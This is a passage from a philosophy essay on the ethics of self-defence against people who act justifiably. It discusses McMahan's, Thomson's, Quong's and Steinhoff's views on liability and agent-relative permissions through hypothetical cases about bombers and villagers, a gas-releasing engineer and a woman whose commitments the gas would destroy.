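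McMahan disagrees with Thomson about the third track. He thinks the bystander may turn the trolley onto the other man even if the bystander could turn it onto himself, but that the other man may send it back if he has a switch. McMahan is more hesitant about the villagers. He leans towards letting them deflect the debris into the plane, but doubts that they may set off a new explosion that would protect them and destroy the plane. He rejects flying the plane into the debris by remote control. So a person might be allowed to turn a danger back on someone who still has his right against harm. If so, Hosein's shield does not prove that the airmen are liable.

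### Who owes whom afterwards

Steinhoff argues that the airmen are liable by considering who would owe compensation afterwards. Villagers maimed by the bombing could demand compensation from the airmen, but if the villagers defended themselves successfully, the airmen could demand nothing for their injuries. He concludes, in a passage McMahan quotes, that "the bombers have wronged the innocents, and not vice versa".

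*Self-Defense and Rights* (Thomson 1977) gives some support to the claim about the villagers. In her example, a child will die without protein, and the only source is a steak in the locked freezer of someone who is away for the weekend. You may break in and take it, but you must pay for the damage and replace the steak. Thomson thinks this proves that you infringed a right of the owner's, since otherwise you would owe nothing. However, she does not suppose that the trolley driver owes compensation to the heirs of the man he kills, so she does not think that every justified killer has to pay.

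In the same lecture, she also said that if I kill an innocent threat to my life, I do owe compensation, because I took a life to save mine. This is a problem for Steinhoff's claim about the airmen, since it would be strange to owe compensation for killing a man who was falling through the air but not for killing five people who were risking their lives to save 100.

McMahan tests the argument with a case about insulin. A passer-by finds a man in a diabetic coma who will die within minutes. The house across the street has plenty of insulin, but the owner is out, so she breaks in and takes some. The law requires her to pay for the insulin and the damage, and many people think morality does too. But if the owner had been at home and refused to give her any, he would not have been permitted to injure her to stop her taking it. So someone can have a duty to pay without being liable to defensive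 force. McMahan explains that liability to defensive force, unlike a duty to pay afterwards, would allow others to prevent her justified act.

Similarly, a homeowner who loses her house to a new road has a claim to compensation, but that claim does not entitle her to break the bulldozer driver's arm.

Both examples are about property, though, and people may not seriously injure even thieves to protect small amounts of property. So perhaps the insulin is simply worth too little to injure anyone over, and the passer-by's good reason is irrelevant. We can test this by considering milder force. The owner may surely shove a burglar who wants to sell the insulin, but it seems wrong to shove a passer-by who needs it for a dying man, so her reason does make a difference.

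That difference might still come from the owner's duty to hand the insulin over, which Mara does not share. McMahan considers a version in which giving it up would be so great a sacrifice that the owner has no duty to make it. He thinks the passer-by may still take it and the owner may thwart her, but not by causing her serious harm. This version is closest to Mara's case, but intuitions about it are also the least steady. If losing the insulin would leave the owner blind, many people might think he could fight for it.

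McMahan goes further and doubts that the passer-by owes anything. She has already given up her time, and she came across the diabetic only by chance. Ideally everyone would contribute to a fund for such losses. Without one, he thinks, the diabetic should pay, because he benefited and, even after paying, will be far better off than if nobody had helped him. His duty to pay is based on fairness, not liability, since he was unconscious and did nothing.

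By the same reasoning, the five whom the gas saves should compensate Mara, and her claim to compensation has no bearing on what she may do to the engineer. But it is reasonable to ask a homeowner to stand aside partly because the money will buy her another house, and Mara cannot replace her commitments that way. The demolition case is therefore weak support for asking Mara to accept the loss, although it still shows that owing someone compensation does not make a person liable to be injured by her.

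### Why a justification might protect

McMahan's argument that a justification rules out liability starts from fairness. When someone must suffer a harm, liability depends on who should bear it as a matter of justice, and this is often the person responsible for the fact that someone must be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with one of his cases, in which a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control and will kill a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable, although she is not at fault, because she chose to do something she knew to be risky.

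McMahan holds that the airmen, unlike the driver, are not liable, even though they know that their bomb will kill five people, because he adds an exception for anyone whose act is justified given all the facts. The driver's trip was reasonable on her evidence but wrong given what it would do to the pedestrian, while the bombing is right on both the evidence and the facts. The exception has an awkward result, since someone who kills by bad luck gets less protection than someone who kills knowingly. Still, the bombing will save 100 people, while the driver's trip did nothing that could make up for a death.

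A related worry is about calling people liable when they only did what they had to. The encyclopedia cites Tadros and others for the thought that gambles are typically optional, so it is fair for a gambler to bear the consequences when one turns out badly. On this view, it is less fair to impose them on someone who had good reason to think she was required to act. This would protect an engineer who had to open the valve to save a hundred people. An engineer who could permissibly have let the five die has a weaker claim to that protection, because he chose to involve Mara.

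Quong reaches the same conclusion about the airmen for a different reason. On his account, as the encyclopedia describes it, a person becomes liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they have. Suppose a homeowner shoots at a stranded motorist because she mistakes him for his twin, an escaped murderer. Her evidence supports shooting at him, but only on the false assumption that he has no right not to be shot. The airmen justify the bombing on the grounds that the villagers' right to life is outweighed, so they don't treat the villagers as lacking that right.

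David Clark objected in 2026 that Quong's account exempts too many people from liability. Someone who wrongly believes that he has a lesser-evil justification also acknowledges his victim's rights, so he isn't liable either. An engineer who misread his instruments and was about to release the gas when nobody was in danger would keep his full protection from defensive harm while he ruined Mara's life for nothing. That is hard to accept and counts against Quong's theory as a general account of liability, but it does not show that the engineer is liable when he has read the instruments correctly.

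A 2025 article by Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich would also seem to protect someone who interferes justifiably. On most accounts, a person is liable only if he threatens to wrong someone by infringing her rights. Bowen and Goodrich instead require that he act impermissibly, all things considered. Their requirement explains how a person could be liable for attacking a consenting victim or for harming animals, even if animals have no rights. It also appears to imply that justified threateners are never liable, because they act permissibly. This is an inference from the proposal as the encyclopedia reports it, and the examples there concern people who act impermissibly without wronging anyone. The airmen, by contrast, infringe rights but act permissibly. Someone who agrees with Hosein could accept what Bowen and Goodrich say about animals and insist that a person can also become liable by infringing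 a right.

### Strangers and enemies

McMahan's main objection to calling the airmen liable is that third parties could then permissibly shoot them too. If the airmen have lost their right against attack because of what they are about to do, it shouldn't matter who attacks them. Thomson accepted this for her own cases. She called the coming violation an "entirely impersonal fact", and held that a stranger as well as the victim may act on it.

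The consequence looks much worse for the airmen. A stranger with nothing at stake could permissibly kill five airmen who were risking their lives to save 100 people, and the airmen would have no right to shoot back because they are liable. The airmen's compatriots would also have a liability justification for killing them, and so would the enemy soldiers, whose unjust war put the civilians in danger and made the bombing necessary.

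A defender of liability can say that none of these people may shoot because the 100 would then die, and that this is separate from whether the airmen are liable. McMahan answers with a variant in which the enemy soldiers have had a change of heart and can make sure that the 100 survive, but cannot tell the airmen. The soldiers can save the villagers by shooting down the plane, and then spare the 100. If they hold their fire, the airmen will save the 100 and kill the villagers. If the airmen are liable, the soldiers should presumably shoot, since they would save five innocent people by killing five who have no right against it. McMahan finds it hard to believe that the airmen have no right against being killed by the people whose wrongdoing made their mission necessary.

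His variant isn't decisive. The soldiers' war has endangered the villagers too, so the soldiers have a special reason to protect them, as McMahan acknowledges. And if the soldiers are ready to spare the 100, the bombing is no longer the only way to save them, which may weaken the justification that was supposed to protect the airmen.

Another reply is that someone can be liable to harm from some people but not from others. Perhaps the airmen have lost their right not to be harmed by the villagers but have kept that right against the enemy soldiers. McMahan thinks this view would become too complicated. Its defenders would probably want to say that the airmen are also liable to harm from the villagers' families and neutral strangers, but not from the airmen's own allies or enemies, and it is hard to see what principle would separate these groups.

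It would be easier to defend the narrower view that a justified threatener is liable only to those whose rights he is about to infringe. Rights often hold against particular people, as a debtor owes money only to his creditor, and even Thomson's conclusion concerns a right that *you* not kill him. But this view gives up the stranger's permission to help, which Thomson thought went together with the victim's permission. It also allows the villagers to kill the airmen while denying the airmen any right to defend themselves. McMahan asks what could explain this imbalance when, even on the assumptions most favourable to the villagers, both sides are justified. The only difference he can find is that the airmen attacked first, which they were justified in doing.

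### The engineer

Thomson's argument depends on how stringent a right is, not on whether it protects the body. She counts the right a rapist violates as very stringent, and the seriousness of rape does not depend on lasting physical injury. So if infringing a right is enough to make someone liable, her argument does not exempt a person who is about to infringe the right to mental integrity.

Even if the engineer is liable to defensive harm, it is unclear whether Mara would be permitted to kill him, though she would almost certainly be permitted to break his arm. Thomson thinks you may kill even a blameless aggressor to save your eyes or your legs. If he would take only your left foot, she leaves open whether it matters if he is at fault. Mara's loss is about as bad as losing a limb, so it is close to the left-foot case, and the engineer is not at fault.

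In the main case, however, Mara may not break the engineer's arm even if he is liable in Hosein's sense, because he could not then open the valve and the five would die. Liability would matter if she could harm him without stopping the rescue. Suppose she has a fan that will blow the gas into his cabin once the five are safe, so that he loses his deepest commitments and she keeps hers. On Hosein's view, she may presumably switch it on. McMahan might allow this too, because she would be sending an existing danger back to its source, but he would not say that the engineer had lost his right not to be harmed in this way.

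If the engineer's liability lets Mara break his arm, which goes further than Hosein's view, then a stranger could also break it for her, even though the stranger had nothing to lose and five people would die. So could a poisoner who had put the five in danger, and the engineer would have no right to push him away. Saying that the engineer is liable only to Mara avoids these results, but it still means that she may injure him and he may not even fend her off, although his interference is justified. More plausibly, he is not liable and keeps his right against injury.

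The engineer's job might change this. McMahan notes that soldiers have a professional duty to accept some risk to spare bystanders, though under the American counterinsurgency manual they need not give up their lives. If the engineer's post came with a duty to take the effects of the gas himself whenever he could, Mara might have been enforcing that duty when she turned on the fan. McMahan is unsure whether such duties are enforceable when the person has had no chance to carry them out, and even if they are, he thinks they would not justify every means of enforcing them. A volunteer who happened to be near the valve would have no such duty.

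If the engineer is not liable, then breaking his arm infringes his rights, and Mara needs some other justification. She may well have an excuse, since few people would blame her much for lashing out at a man who was about to destroy what she lived for. Some of the sympathy for the villagers may reflect the same thought. But Thomson insists that excuses apply only to wrong acts. To be permitted to hurt him, Mara would need a reason that does not also apply to a stranger.

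## Whether both sides may act at once, and a permission to put oneself first

Because Mara's commitments are hers, she has a reason to protect them that a stranger lacks. If this reason permits her to resist, and the five lives permit the engineer to carry on, then each may try to stop the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jeremy Waldron for the charge that such a result is paradoxical, since two people could each be justified in trying to kill the other and survive. In a 2000 essay, Waldron asks whether a justification must hold from a standpoint beyond the agent's own, such as society's or God's, or whether it can be relative to the agent. From God's standpoint, one outcome at the valve is better than the other, and it is hard to see how both people could be right to pursue what they want, though this is easier to see from each person's own standpoint.

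### Two permissions in conflict

Part of the paradox disappears because a liberty, unlike a claim, puts nobody under a duty to let its holder succeed. The engineer can be at liberty to open the valve while Mara is at liberty to jam it. But she can't be at liberty to jam it if he has a claim against her that she leave it alone. So someone who thinks she must leave it alone has to show that he has such a claim, or that she has some other duty, perhaps to the five, and not just that he is right to act. Steinhoff, in *Self-Defense as Claim Right, Liberty, and Act-Specific Agent-Relative Prerogative*, gives an example in which someone has a claim against interference without being justified. If everyone had promised not to interfere with your killing a cat, they would wrong you by interfering, but you still wouldn't be justified in killing it. The engineer, conversely, may have a justification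 but no claim.

Breaking his arm is different, because if he keeps his claim against injury, Mara has no liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to injure him. She needs the kind of permission he has towards her, a permission to infringe a right that the other person still holds.

This also answers a puzzle that McMahan (2005) raised in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* about a bomber and the civilians below him. He asked how each side could have a right to kill the other while lacking a right not to be killed. If both permissions are permissions to infringe, each side keeps its right not to be killed, and the other may infringe it. This is consistent, but each side needs a reason strong enough to outweigh a right against serious harm. The engineer's reason is saving the five lives, and Mara's cannot be that her resistance makes things better overall.

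### The gladiators

We can fairly easily imagine two people who are each justified, on their evidence, in attacking the other. Two travellers meet on a dark road, each with good grounds for thinking the other is a murderer. Both are mistaken, and neither would be justified if they knew the facts.

McMahan offers a case in which nobody is mistaken. Guards at the Colosseum tell two prisoners of war that they must fight to the death as gladiators, or both will be killed. Nothing about either man gives him a duty to die for the other. They can't both have a duty to give way, because the guards would then kill them both. Tossing a coin might be the best solution, but they can't communicate, or the Emperor has threatened to kill them both if the fight looks rigged. It is better for one to live than for neither to, so each has a lesser-evil justification for trying to kill the other, at least if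 fighting makes it more likely that one of them survives. McMahan adds that the same point applies to two people who climb at the same moment into a lifeboat that can hold only one.

If he is right, moral symmetry is possible even when everyone knows all the facts. But the gladiators' case differs from Mara's. A spectator who cared equally about both gladiators would want them to fight and wouldn't mind who won, whereas at the valve the same spectator would want the engineer to win. Each gladiator can appeal to a good that anyone would recognise, the survival of one man instead of none, and Mara can't appeal to anything like that. The case refutes the claim that two people can never both be justified in attacking each other, but it doesn't show that she is justified.

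Whether a justified threatener is liable to defensive harm is a separate question from whether harming him is permissible, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends Mapel (2010), *Moral Liability to Defensive Killing and Symmetrical Self-defense*, on this distinction. A threatener might be liable even though harming him would be wrong, as Hosein thinks of the airmen before their bomb drops. He might also not be liable even though his victim is permitted to harm him. Someone who thinks that Mara and the engineer may each act against the other, and that neither has lost any rights, must accept that the second combination is possible.

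### Extra weight for one's own interests

The best argument for that combination relies on an agent-relative permission, which allows a person to give her own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. Philosophers first used the idea to explain why people may refuse to make large sacrifices to help others. You may keep your second kidney even if a stranger needs it more than you do. Samuel Scheffler gave the idea its standard form in 1982, and Shelly Kagan objected in 1989 that there was no good way to confine it to refusals. If my interests count for extra when I decide whether to help you, why shouldn't they count for extra when I decide whether to harm you? Harming is harder to justify than failing to help, so the extra weight will justify it less often, but it still counts.

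Kagan meant this as a criticism, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers of self-defence have accepted the conclusion and used it. It lets them say that you may kill the man who is falling towards you without claiming that he has lost any rights by falling. It also means that he may fight back, since he has the same permission as you. Quong said in an interview for the Carnegie Council that he appeals to a permission of this kind when the person who threatens you isn't responsible for the threat.

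In 2005 McMahan applied the idea to people who justifiably threaten others. As he later summarised it, the villagers have an agent-relative permission, which strangers don't share, to defend their right against the airmen, provided they have no duty to give their lives for the mission. He assumed that this permission amounts to a justification and that a justification protects against liability, so the villagers do not become liable by aiming their gun. The airmen are not liable either, and they too now face people about to infringe their rights, so they have an agent-relative permission to kill the villagers first. McMahan called this a symmetrical defence case. The view seemed to him at the time to fit what people believe about both sides, and it avoided the claim that any passing stranger could shoot the airmen down.

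### Quong and the violinist

Quong's 2016 article, *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, gives two arguments for the permission. According to the abstract, the first begins with a famous case in which most people think you may do something that results in an innocent person's death, although he is not liable and his death does not serve a greater good. The case is Thomson's violinist. Music lovers have kidnapped you and connected a famous violinist's circulatory system to yours because he has a fatal kidney disease. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months and die if you unplug yourself. Quong argues that unplugging yourself is relevantly similar to deliberately killing a nonliable person in self-defence, so if one is permissible the other can be too.

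Steinhoff (2016) replies in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* that the argument works only if the violinist has a right not to be unplugged, and that the violinist has no such right. He says no Western legal system would let the violinist's dependants sue you for wrongful death, and Quong believes that infringing a right calls for compensation. If unplugging the violinist infringes no right, the case can't show that people may infringe rights to protect themselves.

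This seems a serious objection to the first argument. When you unplug the violinist, you stop him from using your kidneys, which were never his. The engineer isn't using any part of Mara, and his unbroken arm isn't something she has lent him. Quong could answer that in both cases an innocent person dies or suffers because someone else has put her own interests first, but the violinist case could also be explained by the simpler claim that nobody has a right to another person's kidneys.

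Quong's position also has a limit that matters for Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports him as holding that Workman may kill Engineer "at least when this does not prevent the saving of the five". Workman's grenade does prevent it, and so would everything Mara can do to keep the valve shut. This formulation neither endorses nor rules out resistance that lets the five die. It clearly supports her only where the five are safe, as when she waits until the gas has saved them and then uses a fan to send it back to the engineer.

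In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), Quong treats the permission as a third kind of justification, alongside liability and lesser evil. He needs further principles to limit it, because a permission to harm innocent people for one's own sake could easily go too far. One question raised in the encyclopedia is why it wouldn't let a starving person eat a baby.

### The bystander on the bridge

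That worry is the main reason McMahan gave up his view. In the early 1990s he considered using an agent-relative permission to justify killing an attacker who is not to blame, but rejected it because it would also let an innocent person kill a bystander to save herself. He later thought Quinn's distinction between two kinds of harm might avoid this problem. Opportunistic harm makes use of the victim, while eliminative harm only removes an obstacle or threat. If opportunistic harm is harder to justify, the permission might be strong enough to let the villagers kill the airmen but too weak to let anyone use a bystander as a shield.

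McMahan then described a case in which a bystander is merely in the way. You are running from a murderer, and your only escape is over a narrow, wobbly public bridge where a woman is sitting. In one version, your running will shake the bridge and she will fall to her death. In the other, you must first shake her off deliberately. You don't need her in either version, since you would escape even if she weren't there. Shaking her off harms her eliminatively, as the villagers would harm the airmen, whereas if you merely run, you don't intend her to fall. If the permission covers killing the airmen, it should cover both acts, but few people think you may do either.

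Quong replied in 2009 that you can use a person by using what belongs to her. If you take someone's medicine and swallow it yourself, you exploit her even if you never touch her. Quong thought the woman had a prior claim to her place on the bridge. Since the bridge can hold only one person, stepping onto any part of it "is effectively to seize the whole bridge". On this account, you use her space to save yourself, so the killing is opportunistic after all.

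McMahan accepts the point about medicine but not the one about the bridge. The bridge is public, and sitting on it first doesn't give her anything like ownership. Even if you owned the bridge, it would still be wrong to run onto it knowing that she would die, unless perhaps you had expressly warned her not to trespass. Shaking her off looks like removing an obstacle and nothing like exploiting a resource. He also notes that Quong discussed only the version in which you run.

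McMahan seems right about the ownership of the bridge, but someone who believes in the permission can reject an earlier step in his argument. He reasons that if neither the airmen nor the woman on the bridge is liable, the same permission must apply to both. But liability need not be the only relevant difference, since the airmen are about to infringe the villagers' rights and the woman isn't about to infringe anyone's. McMahan's own 2005 permission was to defend a right against infringement, which does not obviously include doing whatever keeps one alive.

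Steinhoff describes self-defence in much this way, though he also thinks that justified attackers are liable. On his account, a defender may give especially great weight to her interest in defending herself, which distinguishes self-defence from most other acts. A permission tied to that one kind of act would not extend to the woman on the bridge. But this reply needs to explain why being the source of the danger should count against the airmen if they have done nothing to weaken their claims. One possible explanation is that a person has a special interest in not letting others infringe her rights. That seems true when the infringement is wrongful, but it is less clear when the infringement is justified.

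### Six bystanders for five villagers

McMahan's other argument is that the permission would let people kill more innocent people than they save. Most people who accept the permission also think that deliberately killing a nonliable person is considerably harder to justify than killing her as a side effect. So if the permission lets five villagers deliberately kill five airmen, it must also let them kill a larger number as a side effect. Suppose they can save themselves by jamming the bomb doors, which leaves the airmen unharmed but kills six innocent bystanders as a side effect. By this reasoning, they may do that too, and perhaps may kill more than six.

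Suppose, using invented figures, that a person must save the equivalent of three lives for each one she takes as a side effect, and six for each one she takes deliberately. The villagers may then deliberately kill five airmen only if their own five lives count as thirty, so each villager must be allowed to multiply the value of her life by six. But thirty is also enough to justify killing ten bystanders as a side effect. (The 100 civilians die either way, so we can leave them out.) Few people think that anyone may kill ten bystanders, or even six, to save five people including herself.

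The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that intention matters. If taking a life deliberately and taking one as a side effect required the same justification, the villagers could kill no more bystanders than airmen. Thomson and Scanlon doubt that intention makes this difference, so they could reject the argument here, although a permission to kill even five bystanders would trouble most people. The second assumption is that the extra weight stays the same whoever the victim is. A defender of an act-specific permission can deny this and say that the villagers' lives count sixfold against the airmen but not against people who have nothing to do with the bombing. This reply needs the same explanation as it did in the bridge case. Without one, it only lists the cases in which the permission gives acceptable results.

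These arguments do not rule out every agent-relative permission, and McMahan still relies on one. He thinks the villagers may jam the bomb doors if the jamming itself harms nobody, but that a disinterested stranger may not do it for them, because the stranger would be preventing the rescue of 100 people to save five. The villagers must therefore have a permission that the stranger lacks. On this view, people may sometimes put themselves first by blocking a rescue, but not by killing the rescuer.

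### When the good has already been done

In the original case, the villagers have two reasons not to shoot. Shooting would thwart the mission, and it would kill people who are not liable. McMahan isolates the second reason with cases in which the 100 civilians will be saved whatever the villagers do. In the first, the villagers can make the plane crash into the military target, which would destroy the target and save both the civilians and themselves. He thinks they may not do this, even though everyone except the airmen would survive, because they would be using the airmen as a kind of missile.

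He is less sure when the bomb has already fallen and the debris is on its way. He relies on a distinction he drew in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) between redirecting a threat, as when someone diverts a trolley, and creating a new one. The villagers could set off an explosion that deflects the debris but destroys the plane. He compares them to five people trapped on a trolley track who could derail the trolley only with a bomb that would kill five others nearby. He thinks the five may not detonate it. If they instead have a switch that would send the trolley onto a track where five other people are trapped, it seems to him that a stranger may not throw the switch but that the five perhaps may. Turning an existing danger away from oneself could fall morally between refusing to make a great sacrifice to save a person and killing her in other ways.

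This uncertainty leaves room for a limited permission to harm. Suppose the gas has saved the five and is now drifting towards Mara's house, and her fan can blow it either into the engineer's cabin or into a neighbour's bedroom. If people may turn an existing danger away from themselves onto someone equally innocent, she could choose either. Most of us would surely want her to choose the cabin. McMahan would say that the engineer's responsibility for the gas makes no difference, because he released it justifiably. McMahan might explain our preference by the engineer's professional duty, if he has one. But we seem to have the same preference when the engineer is a volunteer. That is some evidence that a person who creates a danger has a weaker claim to be spared than a bystander, even when he isn't liable. Quong and Steinhoff need this difference to answer the bridge case, though a preference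 between two victims is much weaker than a permission to kill.

### The engineer, the sister and the stranger

If Mara and the engineer may both act, neither wrongs the other merely by trying to win. She may jam the valve, and he may clear it, lock the control room or hold her back, because saving five lives easily justifies minor force. McMahan thinks even a third party might be permitted to stop the villagers from jamming the bomb doors, though not by killing them, and the engineer has at least as good a reason to stop Mara.

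Serious injury is harder to justify. If the engineer breaks Mara's arm, the five lives have to outweigh that injury as well as the loss of her commitments. If they were only just enough to justify the gas, they would not be enough to justify breaking her arm too. He would also be harming her deliberately, to remove an obstacle, whereas the gas harms her as a side effect. So a rescuer may be permitted to change someone's mind without being permitted to do whatever is needed to overcome her resistance.

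If Mara attacks the engineer, McMahan's earlier view then permits both of them to fight, she to save her commitments and he to save his arm as well as the five. The result would depend on who was stronger or had more help. This is uncomfortable but not incoherent, and the gladiators are in the same position. On McMahan's later view, only the engineer may use force of this kind, because Mara's attack would violate his right. He could defend himself as he could against any other wrongful attacker, even if she was too frightened to be blamed.

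McMahan argues that Mara's permission to put herself first would be separate from any permission her sister has to put Mara first. Mara's comes from being the person threatened, while her sister's would come from their relationship, in the way that parents have special duties to their children. He even thinks it possible that only the second kind exists, so that a parent could be permitted to defend a child who had no permission to defend herself. Seth Lazar, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, goes further and holds that duties to people close to us affect what counts as the lesser evil when we defend them.

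This sort of permission is hard to limit. If a sister may help, it is unclear why a cousin, a close colleague from the refuge or an old friend may not. And if Mara's sister may guard the jammed valve out of love for Mara, then the sister of one of the five may presumably pull her away from it out of love for him. The five are likely to have more people on their side, so help from relatives may do Mara little good, even if it is permissible.

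A stranger who knows all the facts may not jam the valve, since he has no reason to prefer Mara's commitments to five lives. Philosophers disagree about whether she could pass her permission to someone else, for example by hiring a guard. If she could, the distinction between relatives and strangers would matter much less, because anyone she asked could act for her. Much of what seemed objectionable about letting strangers shoot down the airmen would then apply here too. It seems more plausible that a hired guard must be able to justify his actions to the five without appealing to the fact that Mara is paying him.

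### Keeping one's values

The villagers put their lives first. But Mara would survive the gas, and her future might go well, so it isn't obvious that a permission based on self-concern covers what she wants to protect.

There is a good case that the permission to put oneself first covers a person's deepest commitments. Scheffler defended this permission partly in response to Williams's complaint about integrity. People's projects and attachments matter more to them than they would in an impartial ranking of outcomes, and Scheffler thought that morality should take account of this. If that is why people may give their own concerns extra weight, then their deepest commitments are a central example of what the permission protects. It would be odd to let someone refuse to rescue another person because it would take her away from her life's work, but not permit her to keep caring about that work.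 Quong's argument from the violinist case would also support this view if it succeeded, since unplugging yourself saves you from nine months of confinement rather than from death.

How much harm a person may inflict still depends on how much she stands to lose, even if she may give her own loss extra weight. If the permission were only just strong enough to let one person kill another to save her own life, it would let Mara inflict at most a harm about as bad as the one she faced. If losing her commitments is comparable to losing a limb, she might be permitted to destroy the engineer's leg, but not to kill him. On the cautious version of Quong's view, she could injure him even that much only if the five were already safe. Someone about to lose a taste for opera could do much less. If self-concern has weight whether or not its object is admirable, the contempt that the bigot from the earlier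 discussion has for his neighbours also has some weight, but losing it would harm him little and would justify hardly any harm to others.

The permission need not cover everything a person cares about, so it need not allow a collector to injure people to save his paintings, or a fanatic to do so to save his cause. Mara can defend her commitment to the refuge without claiming that she may use force to defend the refuge itself. The gas interferes with her because it directly threatens that commitment. A cut in the refuge's funding could destroy twenty years of work, but it would not interfere with her mind, so the right to mental integrity would give her no complaint about it.

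Resisting to protect one's values can conflict with those values, a difficulty that doesn't arise when someone resists to save their life. Mara believes that nobody should turn a stranger away, but to keep that commitment she would have to jam the valve and leave five strangers to die. A villager who shoots at the plane might regret it, but shooting doesn't conflict with staying alive. By resisting, Mara might lose part of what she was trying to save, and afterwards she might find it hard to go on believing that she held those values at all. This doesn't remove her permission to resist, because people are sometimes permitted to do less than their own ideals demand. It does weaken her case for resisting, by an amount that depends on what she is committed to. Someone defending a religious faith or a devotion to music might face no such conflict.

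## Avoiding, blocking, deceiving and harming

Mara could resist by telling the engineer to stop, leaving town, jamming the valve, lying to him, breaking his arm or killing him. Someone can think one of these is permissible without thinking another is, because the reasons against them differ.

Like the villagers, she has two kinds of reason to weigh. The five lives count against stopping the engineer, however she does it. The engineer also has claims against being injured and perhaps against being lied to, which would count even if nobody's life depended on the valve. If she jams the valve, she lets the five die but does nothing to the engineer. If she blows the gas back into his cabin once the five are safe, she harms him but not the five. If she breaks his arm before the hour, she harms him and lets the five die.

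### Refusing and leaving

Mara has no duty to consent, and she harms nobody by saying so. She may also plead with the engineer. If he is permitted to let the five die, she might honestly persuade him to leave the valve shut. They would then die, but she would only have given him reasons, and the decision would be his. If he is required to open the valve, her pleading is harder to defend, because she would be urging him to do wrong.

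Protest can matter even when it has no chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wayne, who is surrounded by gunmen and will certainly die, but could shoot one or two of them first. Shooting them looks like unnecessary harm because it would not save him, yet many people can't believe that he must die without fighting back. Edmund Flanigan argued in 2023 that we can best justify such resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong. Wayne's attackers are murderers, but the engineer is right to act, so shooting the engineer would not be a fitting protest. Mara may still protest in words, because she keeps her right even though the five lives outweigh it.

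She also has a special reason to protest beforehand, because she may not want to afterwards. If she leaves a signed refusal with her husband, he can use it to show that she never agreed, whatever she says later, and to ask for compensation on her behalf.

In variant (d), Mara can leave town before the hour without making the five worse off. Neither kind of reason counts against leaving, and if she can leave easily, she may not use force instead. Most philosophers accept a necessity condition on self-defence, which rules out harming someone when a milder method would work. The encyclopedia gives the case of a gunman who has chased his victim, who has both a gun and a parachute, to the edge of a cliff. If the victim shoots when he could safely jump, he acts wrongly, though philosophers dispute whether he wrongs the gunman. It is easier to believe that unnecessary force wrongs its target when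 the target, like the engineer, is not to blame.

But leaving usually burdens the person who leaves. Suppose Mara can either escape by jumping from a window, which would break her arm, or stay and save herself by breaking the engineer's leg. A victim may push a murderous attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, even if the victim could have escaped by jumping and breaking his own arm. One explanation is that harm to a liable person counts for less. If the engineer is not liable, harm to him counts in full, so Mara should jump. Even if she may give her own injury some extra weight, the five lives also count against staying to fight.

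In variant (a), the rescuer needs Mara's work, so if she catches a train before he can give her the pill, the five will die. Yet it seems clear that she is permitted to catch it. She withholds from the five only ten years of work beyond what she owes them, so running from the pill is almost the same as declining to help.

### Blocking that lets the five die

Jamming the valve needs more defence. McMahan argues that the villagers may jam the bomb doors. He stipulates that they need not sacrifice themselves to save the 100 civilians. If they need not bring about their own deaths, he reasons, they need not let the airmen kill them either, provided they can prevent it without doing any further harm.

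McMahan compares them to a man trapped on the side track in the trolley case who has two switches. One would turn the trolley away from the five and onto himself, and the other would jam the bystander's switch. Virtually everyone agrees that the man need not turn the trolley onto himself, and McMahan infers that he may also stop the bystander from doing it.

The ratio is worse for the villagers, who would let twenty people die for each of their own lives. If it is proportionate to kill five people to save 100, it may seem that saving the five must be disproportionate if the 100 die as a result. McMahan replies that proportionality depends partly on what a person does, and he gives two cases to show this.

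Suppose a murderer attacks you, and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two bystanders. It would be wrong to throw it. Now suppose you can kill the attacker without harming any bystanders, but he is a surgeon who is due to perform two life-saving operations tomorrow that nobody else can do. Killing him still seems permissible. Two innocent people die either way, but with the grenade you would kill them, whereas by killing the surgeon you would only prevent him from saving them. McMahan concludes that preventing people from being saved weighs less against self-defence than killing them.

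He cites a 1999 article by Matthew Hanser for a general defence of the distinction. Hanser treats preventing people from being saved as different from both killing and letting die, but morally closer to letting die. That seems right in many cases, but less obviously so when the rescue is nearly complete, as when someone cuts a rope that a drowning man is already climbing.

The surgeon example also isn't enough to show that the villagers may jam the bomb doors. The surgeon is a murderer who is liable to be killed, and his patients lose their operations because of his crime, but the airmen have committed no crime. Killing the surgeon prevents operations that are unrelated to his attack, whereas jamming the bomb doors stops the very act that would save people. The surgeon also has only two patients, and if 200 people depended on him, many of us would be less sure that you could kill him. So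 the example supports the view that preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing, but it leaves open how much easier.

### From "need not volunteer" to "may obstruct"

McMahan's inference can't be a general rule. You don't have to spend your savings on an air ambulance for a stranger, but you may not drain the fuel from one that somebody else has sent. Draining the fuel takes away help that was already on its way, whereas not paying only withholds your own. Similarly, a neighbour who hates the noise of the pump has no more duty than Mara to give up his deepest commitments for the five, but he plainly may not jam the valve to get some sleep.

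Mara differs from the neighbour because the gas will enter her lungs and destroy her commitments. If she may jam the valve, it must be because the engineer is about to infringe her right, not just because she has no duty to volunteer. The same is true of the villagers. This makes McMahan's argument weaker than it looks, since the stipulation about volunteering no longer provides most of its support. Someone can consistently accept the stipulation and deny that a person may block a justified infringement. Frowe, for one, denies that even harmless blocking is allowed.

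The inference has another gap when many civilians are in danger. McMahan concedes that with enough civilians in danger, the villagers would have to let the bomb fall. There might even be a number large enough to require them to sacrifice themselves actively. He leaves open whether this second number is larger than the first. If the villagers must let themselves be killed for 500 civilians but need not bring about their own deaths for fewer than 5,000, then with 1,000 in danger they need not volunteer, but they may not jam the doors either. The inference would then fail at 1,000 even if it held at 100.

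McMahan simply assumes that 100 is low enough, and he calls his conclusion provisional. The limit should be lower for Mara, because she will survive. On the invented figures used earlier to compare the gas with death, she stands to lose a quarter of what a villager does. If each villager may block the rescue of twenty people, and the limit shrinks in proportion to the loss, Mara may block the rescue of five, which happens to be the number who need the gas in her case. This calculation proves very little, because it leaves out how much the refuge matters to her, and because the true limit for the villagers could be higher than twenty each. But someone who accepts McMahan's view about the villagers shouldn't be confident that it applies to Mara, and it almost certainly wouldn't apply to her if twenty people needed the gas.

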